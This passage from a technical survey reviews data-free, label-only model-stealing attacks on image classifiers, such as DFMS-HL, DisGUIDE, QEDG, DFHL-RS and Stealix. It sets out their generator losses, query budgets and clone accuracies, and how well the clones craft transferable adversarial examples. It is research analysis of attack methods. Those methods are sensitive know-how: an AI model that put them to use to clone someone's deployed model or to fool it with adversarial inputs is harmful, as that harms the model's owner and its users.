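### What DFMS-HL achieved

For the version without photographs, Sanyal and colleagues drew 50,000 pictures of overlapping triangles, rectangles, circles and ellipses in random sizes and positions, then blurred them, shrank them to 32 × 32 pixels and removed the color. The other attacks on CIFAR-10 used SVHN house numbers or photographs from CIFAR-100 classes unrelated to those in CIFAR-10, such as furniture, flowers and trees.

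| Victim | Proxy images | Victim's accuracy | Clone's accuracy | Query budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Drawn shapes | 95.59% | 84.51% | 8 million |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN house numbers | 95.59% | 84.83% | 8 million |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 unrelated CIFAR-100 classes | 95.59% | 85.53% | 8 million |
| CIFAR-10 | 40 unrelated CIFAR-100 classes | 95.59% | 92.06% | 8 million |
| CIFAR-100 | Drawn shapes | 78.52% | 43.56% | 10 million |
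| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 photographs | 78.52% | 72.83% | 10 million |

On CIFAR-10, drawn shapes worked almost as well as house numbers or photographs of ten unrelated kinds of object. Only the more varied set of 40 classes worked much better. An attacker with a narrow collection of irrelevant photographs may therefore gain little by using them instead of drawn shapes.

House-number images worked much better here than in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, where sending them directly as queries gave 66.6% at best. But the direct attack had only 50,000 distinct images to send, while a generator can keep producing new ones for millions of queries.

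The choice of shapes also matters. Against a slightly less accurate victim, large shapes alone gave 80.34%, small shapes alone gave 56.30%, and a mixture gave 85.92%. Gray shapes did slightly better than colored ones, probably because the victim's labels for them were spread more evenly across its classes.

The researchers also tested the method with parts removed, using drawn shapes and a smaller CIFAR-10 victim. Removing the class-diversity loss lowered accuracy by about 6 percentage points and led the generator to produce far more images of some classes than of others. When the researchers stopped training the discriminator, accuracy fell from 67.03% to 57.06%, and the images degenerated. The attack already performed reasonably well after 1.26 million queries, and its accuracy leveled off before 8 million, so more labels alone would probably not have closed the gap with the victim.

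The reported results without photographs look a little optimistic. Beetham and colleagues reran DFMS-HL against their own victim models and got 79.61% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 35.78% on CIFAR-100, which are 5 and 8 points lower than the reported results.

### Letting two clones disagree

The generator in DFMS-HL learns to produce varied images that resemble the proxies, but nothing in its loss favors images on which the clone is wrong. Finding those was the point of the original game, and Beetham and colleagues restore it by training two clones. The generator's training now maximizes the gap between the clones:

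$$\max_G \;\lVert \mathbf{c}_1(G(z)) - \mathbf{c}_2(G(z)) \rVert$$

The victim no longer appears in the formula, so the attacker can compute the gradient exactly and without queries. The triangle inequality connects this gap to the clones' errors:

$$\lVert \mathbf{c}_1(x) - \mathbf{c}_2(x) \rVert \;\le\; \lVert \mathbf{c}_1(x) - \mathbf{v}(x) \rVert + \lVert \mathbf{c}_2(x) - \mathbf{v}(x) \rVert$$

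If one clone gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.3, at least one of them must be off by 0.3 or more, whatever the victim's answer. The victim's label shows which clone needs more correction.

Under the inequality, the gap can be zero even when both clones are wrong. If they confidently make the same mistake on an image, the generator gets no signal to produce images like it. The clones probably share many mistakes because they learn from the same images and labels.

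Rosenthal, Enouen and colleagues (2023), in *DisGUIDE*, use the same idea. For N images, K classes and two clones, their disagreement loss is

$$L_D = -\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{std}\big(c_{1,k}(x_i),\, c_{2,k}(x_i)\big)$$

where std is the standard deviation, which for two numbers is proportional to the gap between them. DisGUIDE adds the class-diversity loss from DFMS-HL and the replay of old answers from MAZE, but uses no proxy images and no discriminator. The clones differ only in their random starting weights and in small irregularities of computer arithmetic. The chance differences that prevent a clone from matching its victim exactly thus become useful, because they reveal where the labels collected so far leave room for different answers. Both clones train on the same labeled images, so the second one uses no extra queries, and at the end the attacker averages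 their predictions.

Adding disagreement to DFMS-HL works well. Beetham and colleagues paired their finished CIFAR-10 clone from DFMS-HL with a new clone and made another million queries, which raised the first clone's accuracy from 79.61% to 85.06%. Their two-clone attack alone reached 78.72% after 20 million queries, about the same as their run of DFMS-HL, but without any drawn shapes.

Rosenthal and colleagues report that DisGUIDE improves on DFMS-HL's published results for label-only stealing without photographs by 3.42% on CIFAR-10 and 18.48% on CIFAR-100. Nguyen and colleagues reran DisGUIDE and got less favorable results, with accuracies of 81.82% and 50.21% after 10 million queries. Their rerun removed an advantage that DisGUIDE had in the original experiments, where the victim's training images were rescaled to the same range of values as the generator's output. A real attacker would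 rarely know that range.

Nguyen and colleagues also noticed that the clone's accuracy swings widely during the attack. In one run on CIFAR-10, DisGUIDE's clone was 51.43% accurate after 7.4 million queries and 74.10% accurate after 8.8 million. They attribute the swings to the generator, since each update changes the kind of images the clone learns from. Researchers can see the swings because they have a test set, but an attacker without real data can't tell when to stop. Checking the clone against the victim on generated images wouldn't solve this problem, because a clone can match the victim on those images and still fail on photographs.

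Their remedy, MetaDFME, makes the generator change more gradually. Before each batch of queries, it trains a temporary copy of the generator for two steps to make the current clones disagree, and uses the copy to produce the images. It then moves the original generator's weights $\theta_G$ only part of the way toward the copy's weights $\hat{\theta}_G$:

$$\theta_G \leftarrow \theta_G + \eta\,(\hat{\theta}_G - \theta_G)$$

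where η is a small fraction. The original generator thus retains what successive batches have in common. After 10 million queries, the clones reached 85.24% on CIFAR-10 and 56.42% on CIFAR-100. The swings were also much smaller from the second quarter of the attack onward, where average accuracy on CIFAR-10 was already 76.37%, compared with 61.20% for DisGUIDE.

### Why a hundred classes are so much harder

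In the DFMS-HL results, the clone made using drawn shapes had 88% of the victim's accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 55% on CIFAR-100. With the best photographs in each case, the clones had 96% and 93% of their victims' accuracy, so having ten times as many classes caused a large drop only when the attacker had no photographs.

A shortage of queries doesn't explain it either. If the generator spread 10 million queries evenly over 100 classes, each class would get 100,000 labeled images, while the CIFAR-100 training set has 500 per class. The generated images need to contain the details that separate one class from another. Five of the CIFAR-100 classes are kinds of tree, and overlapping circles and triangles are a poor starting point for telling an oak from a maple. Photographs supply textures and outlines that the generator would otherwise have to find by chance.

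Labels make that search harder because each one provides an example of only one class. If the victim has never returned "otter", the clone has no examples of otters and no sound basis for the probability it assigns to that class. The class-diversity loss relies on those probabilities. It can favor images that the clone classifies as otters, but this guidance is unreliable until the victim labels some of them "otter".

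Disagreement between clones doesn't solve this problem, because the images they disagree on need not be spread evenly over the classes. With labels alone, Beetham and colleagues' two-clone attack, which has no class-diversity loss, reached 78.72% on CIFAR-10 but only 9.77% on CIFAR-100. DisGUIDE, which has such a loss, reached 50.21% on CIFAR-100 in Nguyen and colleagues' rerun. The two attacks differ in other ways and were tested on different victims, but a gap of 40 points suggests that balance matters a lot when there are many classes. *CaBaGe* (2024), a later attack that also balances the stored examples it reuses, improved on DisGUIDE's best label-only accuracy by 1.35% on CIFAR-10 and by 5.73% on CIFAR-100.

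An attacker without data may not know how many classes the victim has. Beetham and colleagues tested a version of their attack that adds an output to the clone whenever the victim returns a label for the first time. On CIFAR-10 it reached 74.95%, about 4 points less than when they fixed the number of classes in advance. Ten classes turn up quickly, but with a hundred or more, the generator might never trigger some of them, and the clone would have no output for those classes.

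## How have label-only generator attacks cut their query counts?

DFMS-HL uses no queries to train its generator, but it still sends the victim about 8 million images. Later attacks try to use fewer queries by extracting more information from each answer.

### Answers the clone could have predicted

With only labels to work from, a simple way to train a generator is to pick a class y at random for each image and adjust the generator until the clone puts the image in that class:

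$$\min_G\;\mathbb{E}_{z,y}\big[-\log c_y(G(z))\big]$$

If this works, the generator produces images that the clone confidently classifies as, for example, cats. When the victim also answers "cat", the clone learns almost nothing. Training on a label raises the clone's logit for the returned class in proportion to 1 minus the probability the clone gave that class. If the clone gave "cat" 99%, this factor is 0.01. If the victim returns a class to which the clone gave 5%, the factor is 0.95, which is 95 times as large.

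*Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing* attributes the large query counts of earlier attacks to this loss. It calls images "disputed" when the clone and victim assign them different classes. More queries are probably wasted as an attack goes on, because the images are generated to get confident predictions from the clone. These predictions often differ from the victim's labels at first, but they usually match once the clone is good, so the labels add less information.

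### Training the generator on the clone alone

Zhang, Chen and Lyu (2022), in *IDEAL*, keep the simple loss but limit how far the generator can adapt to the clone. Each round of their attack has three steps:

1. Give the generator new random weights, and pick a random class for each image.
2. Train the generator for five steps on the loss above plus a class-diversity loss like the one in DFMS-HL. This takes no queries.
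3. Send each finished image to the victim once, and train the clone on the labels.

A round uses 250 queries for most victims, so a budget of 250,000 queries allows 1,000 rounds. By comparison, ZSDB3KD needs about 1,000 queries to rebuild the probabilities for a single digit image.

The table gives results for the most accurate victim tested on each data set. Tiny-ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

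| Victim's data | Queries | Victim's accuracy | Clone's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25,000 | 99.35% | 96.51% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100,000 | 92.66% | 86.14% |
| SVHN | 100,000 | 95.28% | 87.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250,000 | 93.85% | 68.82% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2 million | 89.45% | 36.96% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 2 million | 64.53% | 27.95% |

The clone of the digit classifier is nearly as accurate as the victim. On CIFAR-10 the clone is 25 percentage points less accurate, and on CIFAR-100 the gap is 52 points even with eight times as many queries.

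Restarting the generator each round improved accuracy more than the class-diversity loss did. Keeping the same generator from round to round lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 55.32%, while removing the class-diversity loss lowered it only to 62.68%. A generator with new weights probably produces different images each time, while an old one keeps producing images like those the clone has already learned. Training the generator for more than a few steps per round also hurt accuracy, because the images start to fit the clone's quirks.

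Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Efficient Data Free Black-box Adversarial Attack*, train the generator in much the same way. Their attack, which later papers call DFTA, differs mainly in how it trains the clone. If L(x) is the ordinary loss on image x, and x′ is an adversarial example that the attacker computes from x using the clone, DFTA uses

$$L(x)\,\Big(1 + \mathbb{1}[v(x) \neq c(x)] + \mathbb{1}[v(x') = c(x')]\Big)$$

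A disputed image therefore gets twice the weight. The last term adds weight when the victim gives the altered image the same label as the clone, which suggests the two boundaries are close together there. Getting the victim's label for the altered image takes a second query.

DFTA is designed to fool the victim. With 60,000 label-only queries on CIFAR-10, its clone was 61.9% accurate, but 98.0% of its adversarial examples fooled the victim while changing each pixel by at most 8/255 (3% of the range). DFME, given far more queries, produced a clone with almost the same success rate, 97.8%, but an accuracy of only 43.9%.

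### Copying robustness as well

Some owners use adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from adversarial examples with their correct labels. This makes the classifier more robust but takes much more computation, which a thief could avoid by copying the robustness. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) try to do this with DFHL-RS, the method in *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack*. They measure robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly after an attack alters them by up to 8/255 per pixel.

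DFHL-RS first trains a generator on the clone, much as IDEAL does. It stores the images in a memory bank, a collection that the attacker keeps and reuses throughout the attack. Before sending an image, it moves the image toward the clone's boundary by raising the entropy H of the clone's probabilities:

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x H(\mathbf{c}(x))\big)$$

It repeats this step ten times with α = 0.03 and does not limit the total change. The clone then trains on the victim's labels for these high-entropy images.

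An earlier method used "uncertain examples", which it moved toward equal probabilities for all K classes. Yuan and colleagues argue that this crowds the images into the point where all the classes meet, while high-entropy images spread along the boundaries between a few similar classes. Their plots show that difference, but their formulas don't explain it. The formula for uncertain examples minimizes the divergence

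$$\sum_k c_k \log \frac{c_k}{1/K} = \log K - H(\mathbf{c})$$

so it also maximizes entropy. The plots would make sense if the code computed the divergence in the opposite direction, which heavily penalizes any class with a probability near zero. In a test with proxy images, using the older objective lowered robust accuracy by only 0.7 points, while limiting the total change lowered it by 3.1. Much of the advantage in robustness may therefore come from letting the images change freely.

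The main experiment used a CIFAR-10 victim with adversarial training. Robust accuracy here is against AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks.

| Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | 82.57% | 47.91% |
| Clone, high-entropy images (DFHL-RS) | 77.86% | 39.51% |
| Clone, uncertain examples | 74.24% | 34.41% |
| Clone, adversarial examples as queries | 67.78% | 27.89% |
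| Clone, adversarial training on the victim's labels | 36.15% | 11.43% |

Adversarially training the clone itself, the most obvious approach, did worst by far. On CIFAR-100, the DFHL-RS clone reached 51.94% accuracy and 19.30% robust accuracy, 4.82 and 7.53 points below the victim's.

This attack isn't cheap, however. It runs for 300 rounds, each with 500 training steps on batches of 256 images, and every image in every batch takes a new query:

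$$300 \times 500 \times 256 = 38.4 \text{ million}$$

The generator produces only 76,800 images in that time, so the attacker alters and sends each one about 500 times on average. The memory bank saves images but not labels. Halving the budget lowered accuracy to between 73.81% and 75.79% and robust accuracy to between 34.73% and 36.42%, depending on which of the three numbers the researchers halved.

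The clone is also better than others for attacking a robust victim. Its adversarial examples, with changes of up to 8/255, fooled the victim 24.59% of the time, compared with 14.52% for a DFMS-HL clone. An attacker with the victim's own weights succeeded only 31.25% of the time.

### Looking for disputed images

The attack in *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing*, QEDG for short, trains the generator to look for disputed images. The attacker can't know in advance which images the victim will dispute, but images near the clone's boundary are good candidates. The generator minimizes

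$$L_G = L_{\text{clf}} + \alpha L_{\text{harm}} + \beta L_{\text{div}}$$

where $L_{\text{clf}}$ is the simple loss that steers each image toward a chosen class. The harmony loss is the variance of the clone's outputs across the K classes, averaged over N images:

$$L_{\text{harm}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(c_k(x_i) - \bar{c}(x_i)\big)^2$$

where $\bar{c}(x_i)$ is the average output for image $x_i$. With four classes, a confident answer of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% has a variance of 0.173. An even split between two classes has 0.0625, and an even split among all four has zero. The loss therefore moves images to the boundary but doesn't leave them on the border between cats and dogs. It keeps pushing them toward the junction of all the classes, which is only a small part of the boundary.

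The diversity loss counters this by rewarding images of the same class for being unlike one another:

$$L_{\text{div}} = -\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j \neq i} d(x_i, x_j)$$

where d is a measure of dissimilarity based on the angle between two images, treated as lists of numbers. The researchers set α to 5 and β to 0.7, which brings the three losses to similar sizes.

QEDG also gets more training out of each label. Its memory bank stores every image with the victim's answer, and the clone trains on the whole bank in each round. If the clone agrees with the stored label, the attacker flips or rotates the image and assumes the label still holds, which takes no new queries. Images they agree on tend to lie farther from the victim's boundary, so a small alteration is less likely to change their label, and the researchers found that the labels mostly stayed the same. If the clone disagrees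 with the stored label, the attacker leaves the image unaltered and multiplies that image's loss by 5. Raising this weight further soon made the clone worse.

The researchers compared QEDG with their own runs of DFTA and IDEAL, which had larger budgets:

| Victim's data | QEDG queries | QEDG | DFTA and IDEAL queries | DFTA | IDEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5,000 | 80.24% | 20,000 | 64.42% | 58.82% |
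| Fashion-MNIST | 5,000 | 54.95% | 20,000 | 46.95% | 22.48% |
| SVHN | 30,000 | 66.58% | 50,000 | 57.42% | 60.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | 30,000 | 43.86% | 50,000 | 39.45% | 33.88% |
| CIFAR-100 | 200,000 | 22.32% | 400,000 | 20.08% | 18.21% |

QEDG beat both older attacks on every data set with 25% to 60% as many queries, although those attacks scored much higher in their own papers. Its clones are still poor. An accuracy of 80% is low for handwritten digits, and the CIFAR-10 clone is wrong more than half the time.

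The researchers also tested each combination of the three additions on CIFAR-10:

| Additions | Clone's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Harmony loss only | 23.1% |
| Label reuse only | 31.9% |
| Diversity loss only | 40.8% |
| Label reuse and harmony | 31.2% |
| Harmony and diversity | 38.8% |
| Label reuse and diversity | 41.9% |
| All three | 43.8% |

The harmony loss by itself gave the worst clone, and adding it to either of the other two losses lowered accuracy. It helped only when added to both, raising accuracy by 1.9 points. Most of QEDG's success seems to come from the variety of its queries, although its central idea is to query near the boundary. If a generator places every image where the same classes meet, the labels are ambiguous and have little to do with real photographs.

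### Steadier training and harder images

An attack also wastes queries when new images make the clone forget what it learned from old ones. MetaDFME, which uses only labels, addresses this by changing its generator gradually. It also stores up to a million labeled images for reuse. Its clone reached about 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after roughly 2 million queries, a fifth of the full budget. On CIFAR-100, the clone's accuracy averaged 45.35% during the second quarter of the attack, compared with 27.39% for DisGUIDE, which Nguyen and colleagues also ran with only labels.

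The temporary copy of the generator works best if it adapts a little but not too much. Final CIFAR-10 accuracy was about 4 percentage points lower when the copy was trained for one step instead of two, and 2 points lower when it was trained for five.

*KOEnsAttack* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) makes the images harder after the generator has produced them, so the generator only has to produce varied images. Like DisGUIDE, it trains two clones, but with different architectures. The attacker alters each image in a few small steps that increase the disagreement between the clones, then queries the victim with the result. These alterations take extra computing time but no extra queries.

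The attacker also trains the clones so that their logits are as unrelated as possible for every class except the one the victim returned. The label doesn't show how the victim ranks the other classes, so the clones can differ there and still match the victim's answer. An adversarial example that fools two clones this different is more likely to fool the victim too.

Altering the images accounts for most of the improvement. Against a CIFAR-10 victim, Yang and colleagues measured targeted success, which means the victim returns the wrong class chosen by the attacker. The success rate was 49.00% for the basic attack, 55.44% with the logit rule, 93.74% with altered images and 95.44% with both. They don't report the clones' accuracy, so the results don't show whether the method makes better copies.

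Other recent attacks start from a generator that already produces realistic images. Wang and Luan describe QUDA, a label-only attack that combines such a generator with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. *DiMEx* (2026) searches for useful inputs to a diffusion model, a type of image generator, instead of adjusting pixels. The search is meant to avoid the "cold start" of attacks such as DFME, which use many early queries on noise. *DiMEx* assumes that the attacker typically has fewer than 100,000 queries and may receive either labels or probabilities.

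### What a small budget buys

Attackers with no real data have cut their query counts from millions to tens of thousands, but mostly by accepting much less accurate clones of color-image classifiers. With 30,000 queries, QEDG's CIFAR-10 clone was 43.86% accurate. Jindal and colleagues, attacking a different victim, reached 75.64% with the same number of randomly chosen ImageNet photographs. Downloading photographs is still the better way to get a working copy with few queries.

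A less accurate clone can be more useful for making adversarial examples. The QEDG paper reports accuracy and transferability for several CIFAR-10 clones, including one from DaST, an early generator attack. The adversarial examples come from PGD, which takes repeated small steps along the clone's gradient, and they count as successful if the victim returns any wrong class.

| Attack | Queries | Clone's accuracy | Transferability |
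|---|---|---|---|
| DaST | 250,000 | 11.92% | 47.24% |
| DFME | 250,000 | 12.35% | 50.29% |
| IDEAL | 50,000 | 33.88% | 70.86% |
| DFHL-RS | 1 million | 34.82% | 72.36% |
| DFTA | 50,000 | 39.45% | 78.16% |
| QEDG | 30,000 | 43.86% | 78.64% |

Adversarial examples made with QEDG's clone fool the victim in almost four out of five attempts. Those made with DaST's clone, which is barely better than guessing, succeed almost half the time. These tests allowed each pixel to change by up to 32/255, or about an eighth of its range, which is enough for even a bad clone to succeed often. On CIFAR-100, transferability was above 88% for all six attacks, though none of the clones was more than 23% accurate, so the measure hardly separates good clones from bad ones there.

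DFTA originally reported a stronger result, 98.0% with changes of only 8/255, but other teams haven't matched it. The 78.16% in the table was measured with changes up to four times as large, and Yang and colleagues got 52.90% for DFTA after 8 million queries against their own CIFAR-10 victim.

The limits of a small query budget are clearer in targeted attacks. Those made with QEDG's CIFAR-10 clone succeeded only 31.33% of the time. KOEnsAttack's targeted success rate was 97.82% on CIFAR-10, but it used 3 million queries. On CIFAR-100, its rate was 60.48% with 4 million.

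## What do public pretrained models add to an attack?

Most of the generator attacks described so far start with random weights, and their clones learn to recognize objects from images without recognizable objects in them. Attackers can now download networks that have already learned what things look like. Stable Diffusion, for example, generates images to match a written description, called a prompt. Other public networks have learned to classify millions of photographs and need little further training for a new task.

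Neither pretrained weights nor pretrained generators are entirely new to these attacks. Copycat CNN's clones started from pretrained weights in 2018, and Oliynyk and colleagues now describe starting from ImageNet weights as common practice. In 2019, Jagielski and colleagues expected better generators to free some attackers from collecting natural images. *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge* (2023) credits Barbalau and colleagues with an early attack that used a generator pretrained on unrelated images. Newer generators can produce images of almost any everyday object on request, which gives the attacker better inputs to send. They can also give the attacker a more accurate clone to start from, before any queries to the victim.

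### How accurate is a clone before its first query?

*Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest measurement of what public pretrained models add to an attack. The attacker knows the names of the victim's classes, and in the main experiments the victim returns only labels.

1. Have Stable Diffusion draw 200,000 images from prompts such as "a photo of a parachute", and shrink them to the size the victim accepts.
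2. Train the clone on these images, using the class named in the prompt as the label. This takes no queries.
3. Send the victim some of the images, spread evenly over the classes, and train the clone further on the answers.

The victim in this test was a CIFAR-10 classifier with an accuracy of about 94%:

| Clone | Queries | Clone's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on generated images | 0 | 80.6% |
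| Pretrained on generated images | 5,000 | 81.5% |
| Pretrained on generated images | 200,000 | 87.9% |
| Not pretrained | 5,000 | 47.9% |

The victim's first 5,000 answers raised the pretrained clone's accuracy by only about 1 percentage point. Most of this clone's accuracy comes from Stable Diffusion, and the attacker could have had it without the victim. The same must be true of a clone that reached 73.64% on a small subset of ImageNet after 30 queries. Older generator attacks scored about 10% with the same numbers of queries, but they had no pretraining, so the comparison mainly measures how much pretraining helps. The victim's answers mattered more on CIFAR-100, where accuracy rose from 45.5% with no queries to 60.51% with 150,000.

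### Better inputs or a better start?

Another experiment varies the inputs and the starting network separately. Its victims use LoRA, a cheap way to adapt a public network to a new task. LoRA freezes each of the chosen weight matrices W and adds a small correction:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If W is 768 × 768, B can be 768 × 4 and A can be 4 × 768. The owner then trains 6,144 numbers instead of 589,824.

Wang, Teng and colleagues (2025) copy such classifiers with 10,000 queries in *StolenLoRA*. The attacker gives the class names to a language model, which writes varied prompts that specify the subject, background, angle, lighting and style. A fast version of Stable Diffusion then generates images from these prompts. The table compares these images with web photographs sent to the victim using the Knockoff Nets method. "Same" means the clone started from the same public network as the victim, and "other"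 means it started from a different one. The victims returned probabilities.

| Victim's data | Photographs' distance from victim's data | Photographs, other | Generated, other | Photographs, same | Generated, same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256 | 8.94 | 41.34% | 51.75% | 85.69% | 87.62% |
| Indoor scenes | 22.01 | 41.79% | 59.18% | 79.18% | 82.38% |
| Food | 50.04 | 14.47% | 43.16% | 82.53% | 79.00% |
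| CUBS-200 (birds) | 51.44 | 6.77% | 45.70% | 70.95% | 75.35% |
| Flowers | 55.77 | 14.16% | 59.29% | 76.24% | 93.74% |

The distance is the Fréchet Inception Distance, a statistical measure of how much two sets of images differ. With the other starting network, generated images helped on every task, and more so the further the photographs were from the victim's data. The gain was 10 points on Caltech-256 and 45 on flowers. With the same starting network, photographs already worked well, and generated images usually added only a few points. On food, generated images did slightly worse than photographs.

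The choice of starting network therefore made the larger difference, but sharing the victim's starting network may explain only part of it. That network was pretrained with labels on the larger ImageNet-21k collection, while the other was pretrained without labels on the usual ImageNet. A different network that was just as good might have closed much of the gap. The reported success rate of "up to 96.60%", which is the clone's accuracy as a share of the victim's, also comes from the easier setting, where both start from the same pretrained network. The best figure with the other network is 76.09%.

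A variant of the attack saves queries by taking some labels from the prompts. If the clone predicts the class named in the prompt with at least 95% confidence, the attacker accepts that class as the label. The attacker uses the queries on the images where the clone is least confident. This raised accuracy on all five tasks with the other network, by as much as 13 points on Caltech-256, but with the same network it lowered accuracy on flowers by 6 points.

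Wang and colleagues also ran the attack on labels alone. Accuracy on CUBS-200 fell from 75.35% to 67.00% with the same starting network, but accuracy on Caltech-256 rose from 51.75% to 56.69% with the other network. They suggest that hard labels kept the clone from overfitting the generated images.

### When the victim has a public network inside it

Raj, Varma and Arora (2024), in *Examining the Threat Landscape*, asked which victims are easiest to copy for an attacker with a strong public network. Some of their victims were ResNets. Others were vision transformers (ViTs), which divide an image into patches and relate every patch to every other, and which had learned from the larger ImageNet-21k. The attacker sent 5,000 random ImageNet photographs, received only labels, and trained just the last layer of a large vision transformer, ViT-L/16. The results for CIFAR-10 depend on how the owner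 had trained the victim:

| Victim's network | Victim's accuracy, last layer trained | Fidelity | Victim's accuracy, all layers trained | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.74% | 73.20% | 96.54% | 90.89% |
| ResNet-34 | 81.96% | 77.85% | 97.41% | 93.96% |
| ViT-S/16 | 86.38% | 82.31% | 98.33% | 94.01% |
| ViT-B/16 | 94.12% | 91.10% | 98.33% | 91.06% |
| ViT-L/16 | 97.61% | 94.28% | not tested | not tested |

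Vision transformers were much easier to copy than ResNets when owners trained only the last layer, but the difference almost disappeared when owners trained every layer. On Caltech-256, a fully trained ResNet-101 was easier to copy than ViT-B/16, with fidelities of 61.67% and 56.98%.

Higher victim accuracy helps the thief partly because it raises the lowest fidelity possible given the two models' accuracies. With only the last layer trained, that minimum is 92.1% for the ViT-L/16 victim and 63.7% for the ResNet-18 victim. A clone can match an accurate victim mostly by classifying inputs correctly, but to match an inaccurate one it must also reproduce the victim's particular mistakes. The ResNet-18 victim's clone reached 82.97% accuracy, higher than the victim's own.

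Raj and colleagues offer a further explanation. A strong public network can already separate cats from trucks before anyone trains it to, so the owner's last layer has little left to learn. An attacker with similar features has to copy only that layer. For ViT-L/16 with ten classes, the layer is a linear classifier with about 10,000 parameters, and theory shows that linear classifiers are easy to copy.

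They conclude that owners must choose between accuracy and protection from theft. The table suggests that the protection isn't worth the lost accuracy. The victim that best resisted copying misclassified almost a fifth of its images, and the attacker still matched 73% of its answers.

### Finding prompts without class names

The attacks by Shi and Wang and their colleagues need the names of the victim's classes, but a name may not describe the images well. If a satellite classifier has a class named "river", a generator given that name will probably draw a river seen from its bank. *Stealix* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that the attacker has one real image per class, no class names and no skill at writing prompts. The victim returns only labels.

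Their attack uses CLIP, a public network that turns both images and text into lists of numbers, so that a picture and a fitting description get similar lists. For each class c, the attacker keeps ten sets of up to three images: the real one, a generated one that the victim put in class c, and a generated one that it put elsewhere. Each round has three steps:

1. Write a prompt for each set by adjusting 16 word fragments. If $I(x)$ and $T(p)$ are CLIP's lists for image x and prompt p, the loss on each image is $1 - \cos(I(x), T(p))$ if the victim put it in class c, and $\max(0, \cos(I(x), T(p)))$ if it did not.
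2. Have Stable Diffusion draw ten images from each prompt and send them to the victim. The prompt's score is the share of them that the victim puts in class c.
3. Breed new sets with a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection. Keep the best-scoring set, build the others by swapping images between high-scoring sets, and replace some images at random.

A round takes 100 queries per class, so the budget of 500 per class allows five rounds. In one case, the real image for "person" also showed a large dog. The first prompt was gibberish to a human reader but included the word "beagle", and it produced images of dogs, none of which the victim labeled "person". After a dog picture was used as the counterexample, the next prompt was still gibberish but left out the dog, and the victim labeled all ten new images "person".

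EuroSAT is a set of satellite images of ten kinds of land use, PASCAL contains photographs with several objects, and DomainNet mixes photographs with sketches and paintings. The last column gives the accuracy of a clone trained on the victim's own training images, labeled by the victim.

| Victim's data | Victim | Unrelated photographs | Prompts with class names | Stealix | Victim's own images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
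| EuroSAT | 98.2% | 40.1% | 51.2% | 65.9% | 95.6% |
| PASCAL | 82.7% | 22.3% | 24.0% | 40.0% | 34.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.8% | 24.4% | 27.4% | 49.6% | 76.7% |
| DomainNet | 83.9% | 39.3% | 31.9% | 48.4% | 74.6% |

Stealix beat the class-name prompts by 15 to 22 percentage points. It still did better when another network, standing in for a human attacker, wrote descriptions of the satellite images to use as prompts. The clone trained on images generated from those descriptions reached 55.2% accuracy. The victim put only 8.8% of the images generated from "an aerial view of a residential area" in the intended class, compared with 71.0% for Stealix's prompt.

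On CIFAR-10, with 5,000 labels each and similar victims, Stealix reached 49.6%, while Shi and colleagues reached 81.5% with a pretrained clone and 47.9% without pretraining. Starting from a public pretrained model thus seems to help more than better prompts when the classes are everyday objects with known names. The comparison is rough, because class-name prompts gave 27.4% in the Stealix paper and 47.9% in Shi and colleagues' paper, a 20-point gap that may come from details of training.

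The victim's labels help more when the attacker has little other information. With a rival method that learns its prompts from the single real image, the EuroSAT clone reached 59.0% using the victim's labels, but 29.9% when every generated image was given the class of the original image instead.

### Searching inside the generator

*DiMEx* avoids the "cold start" by using Stable Diffusion to generate its queries, without changing the model's weights. Stable Diffusion builds each image from a grid of 16,384 numbers. The attacker searches a small random slice of the possible grids with Bayesian optimization, which uses the results so far to predict which untried point will score best. The score is the entropy of the victim's output, which is highest when the probabilities are spread evenly across the classes. The attacker then sends the victim a cluster of slightly different images generated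 from around each promising point.

This search can't work as described on a victim that returns only labels. A hard label gives one class a probability of 1, so its entropy is always zero and every point gets the same score. The paper still reports label-only results, in terms of fidelity:

| Victim's data | Attack | 2,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DiMEx | 41.5% | 68.9% | 83.1% |
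| CIFAR-10 | DFME | 25.1% | 62.3% | 85.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | DiMEx | 20.0% | 45.0% | 59.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | DFME | 5.0% | 18.0% | 40.0% |

A realistic generator should help most at the beginning, and DiMEx's early lead fits that. On CIFAR-10, the lead had disappeared by 100,000 queries. But the DFME figures are hard to believe, since Zhuang and colleagues got only 23.7% accuracy from DFME on CIFAR-10 using labels alone, after 20 million queries.

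### Is the generator necessary?

*Efficient and Effective Model Extraction* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes E3, an attack that sends real ImageNet photographs to a victim that returns probabilities. The attacker uses a public language model to compare ImageNet class names with the victim's, then draws more photographs from the classes with similar names. With 100,000 queries, the CIFAR-10 clone reached 94.37% accuracy, compared with 94.97% for the victim. In the same tests, DFME reached 40.61% with 20 million queries, 200 times as many.

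Much of that lead of over 50 points comes from a poor run of DFME. The original DFME paper reported 88.1%, and Zhuang and colleagues got 87.4% when the victim returned probabilities, so the lead is probably closer to 7 points. The language network contributed little, since choosing ImageNet photographs at random lowered accuracy by only 0.37 points.

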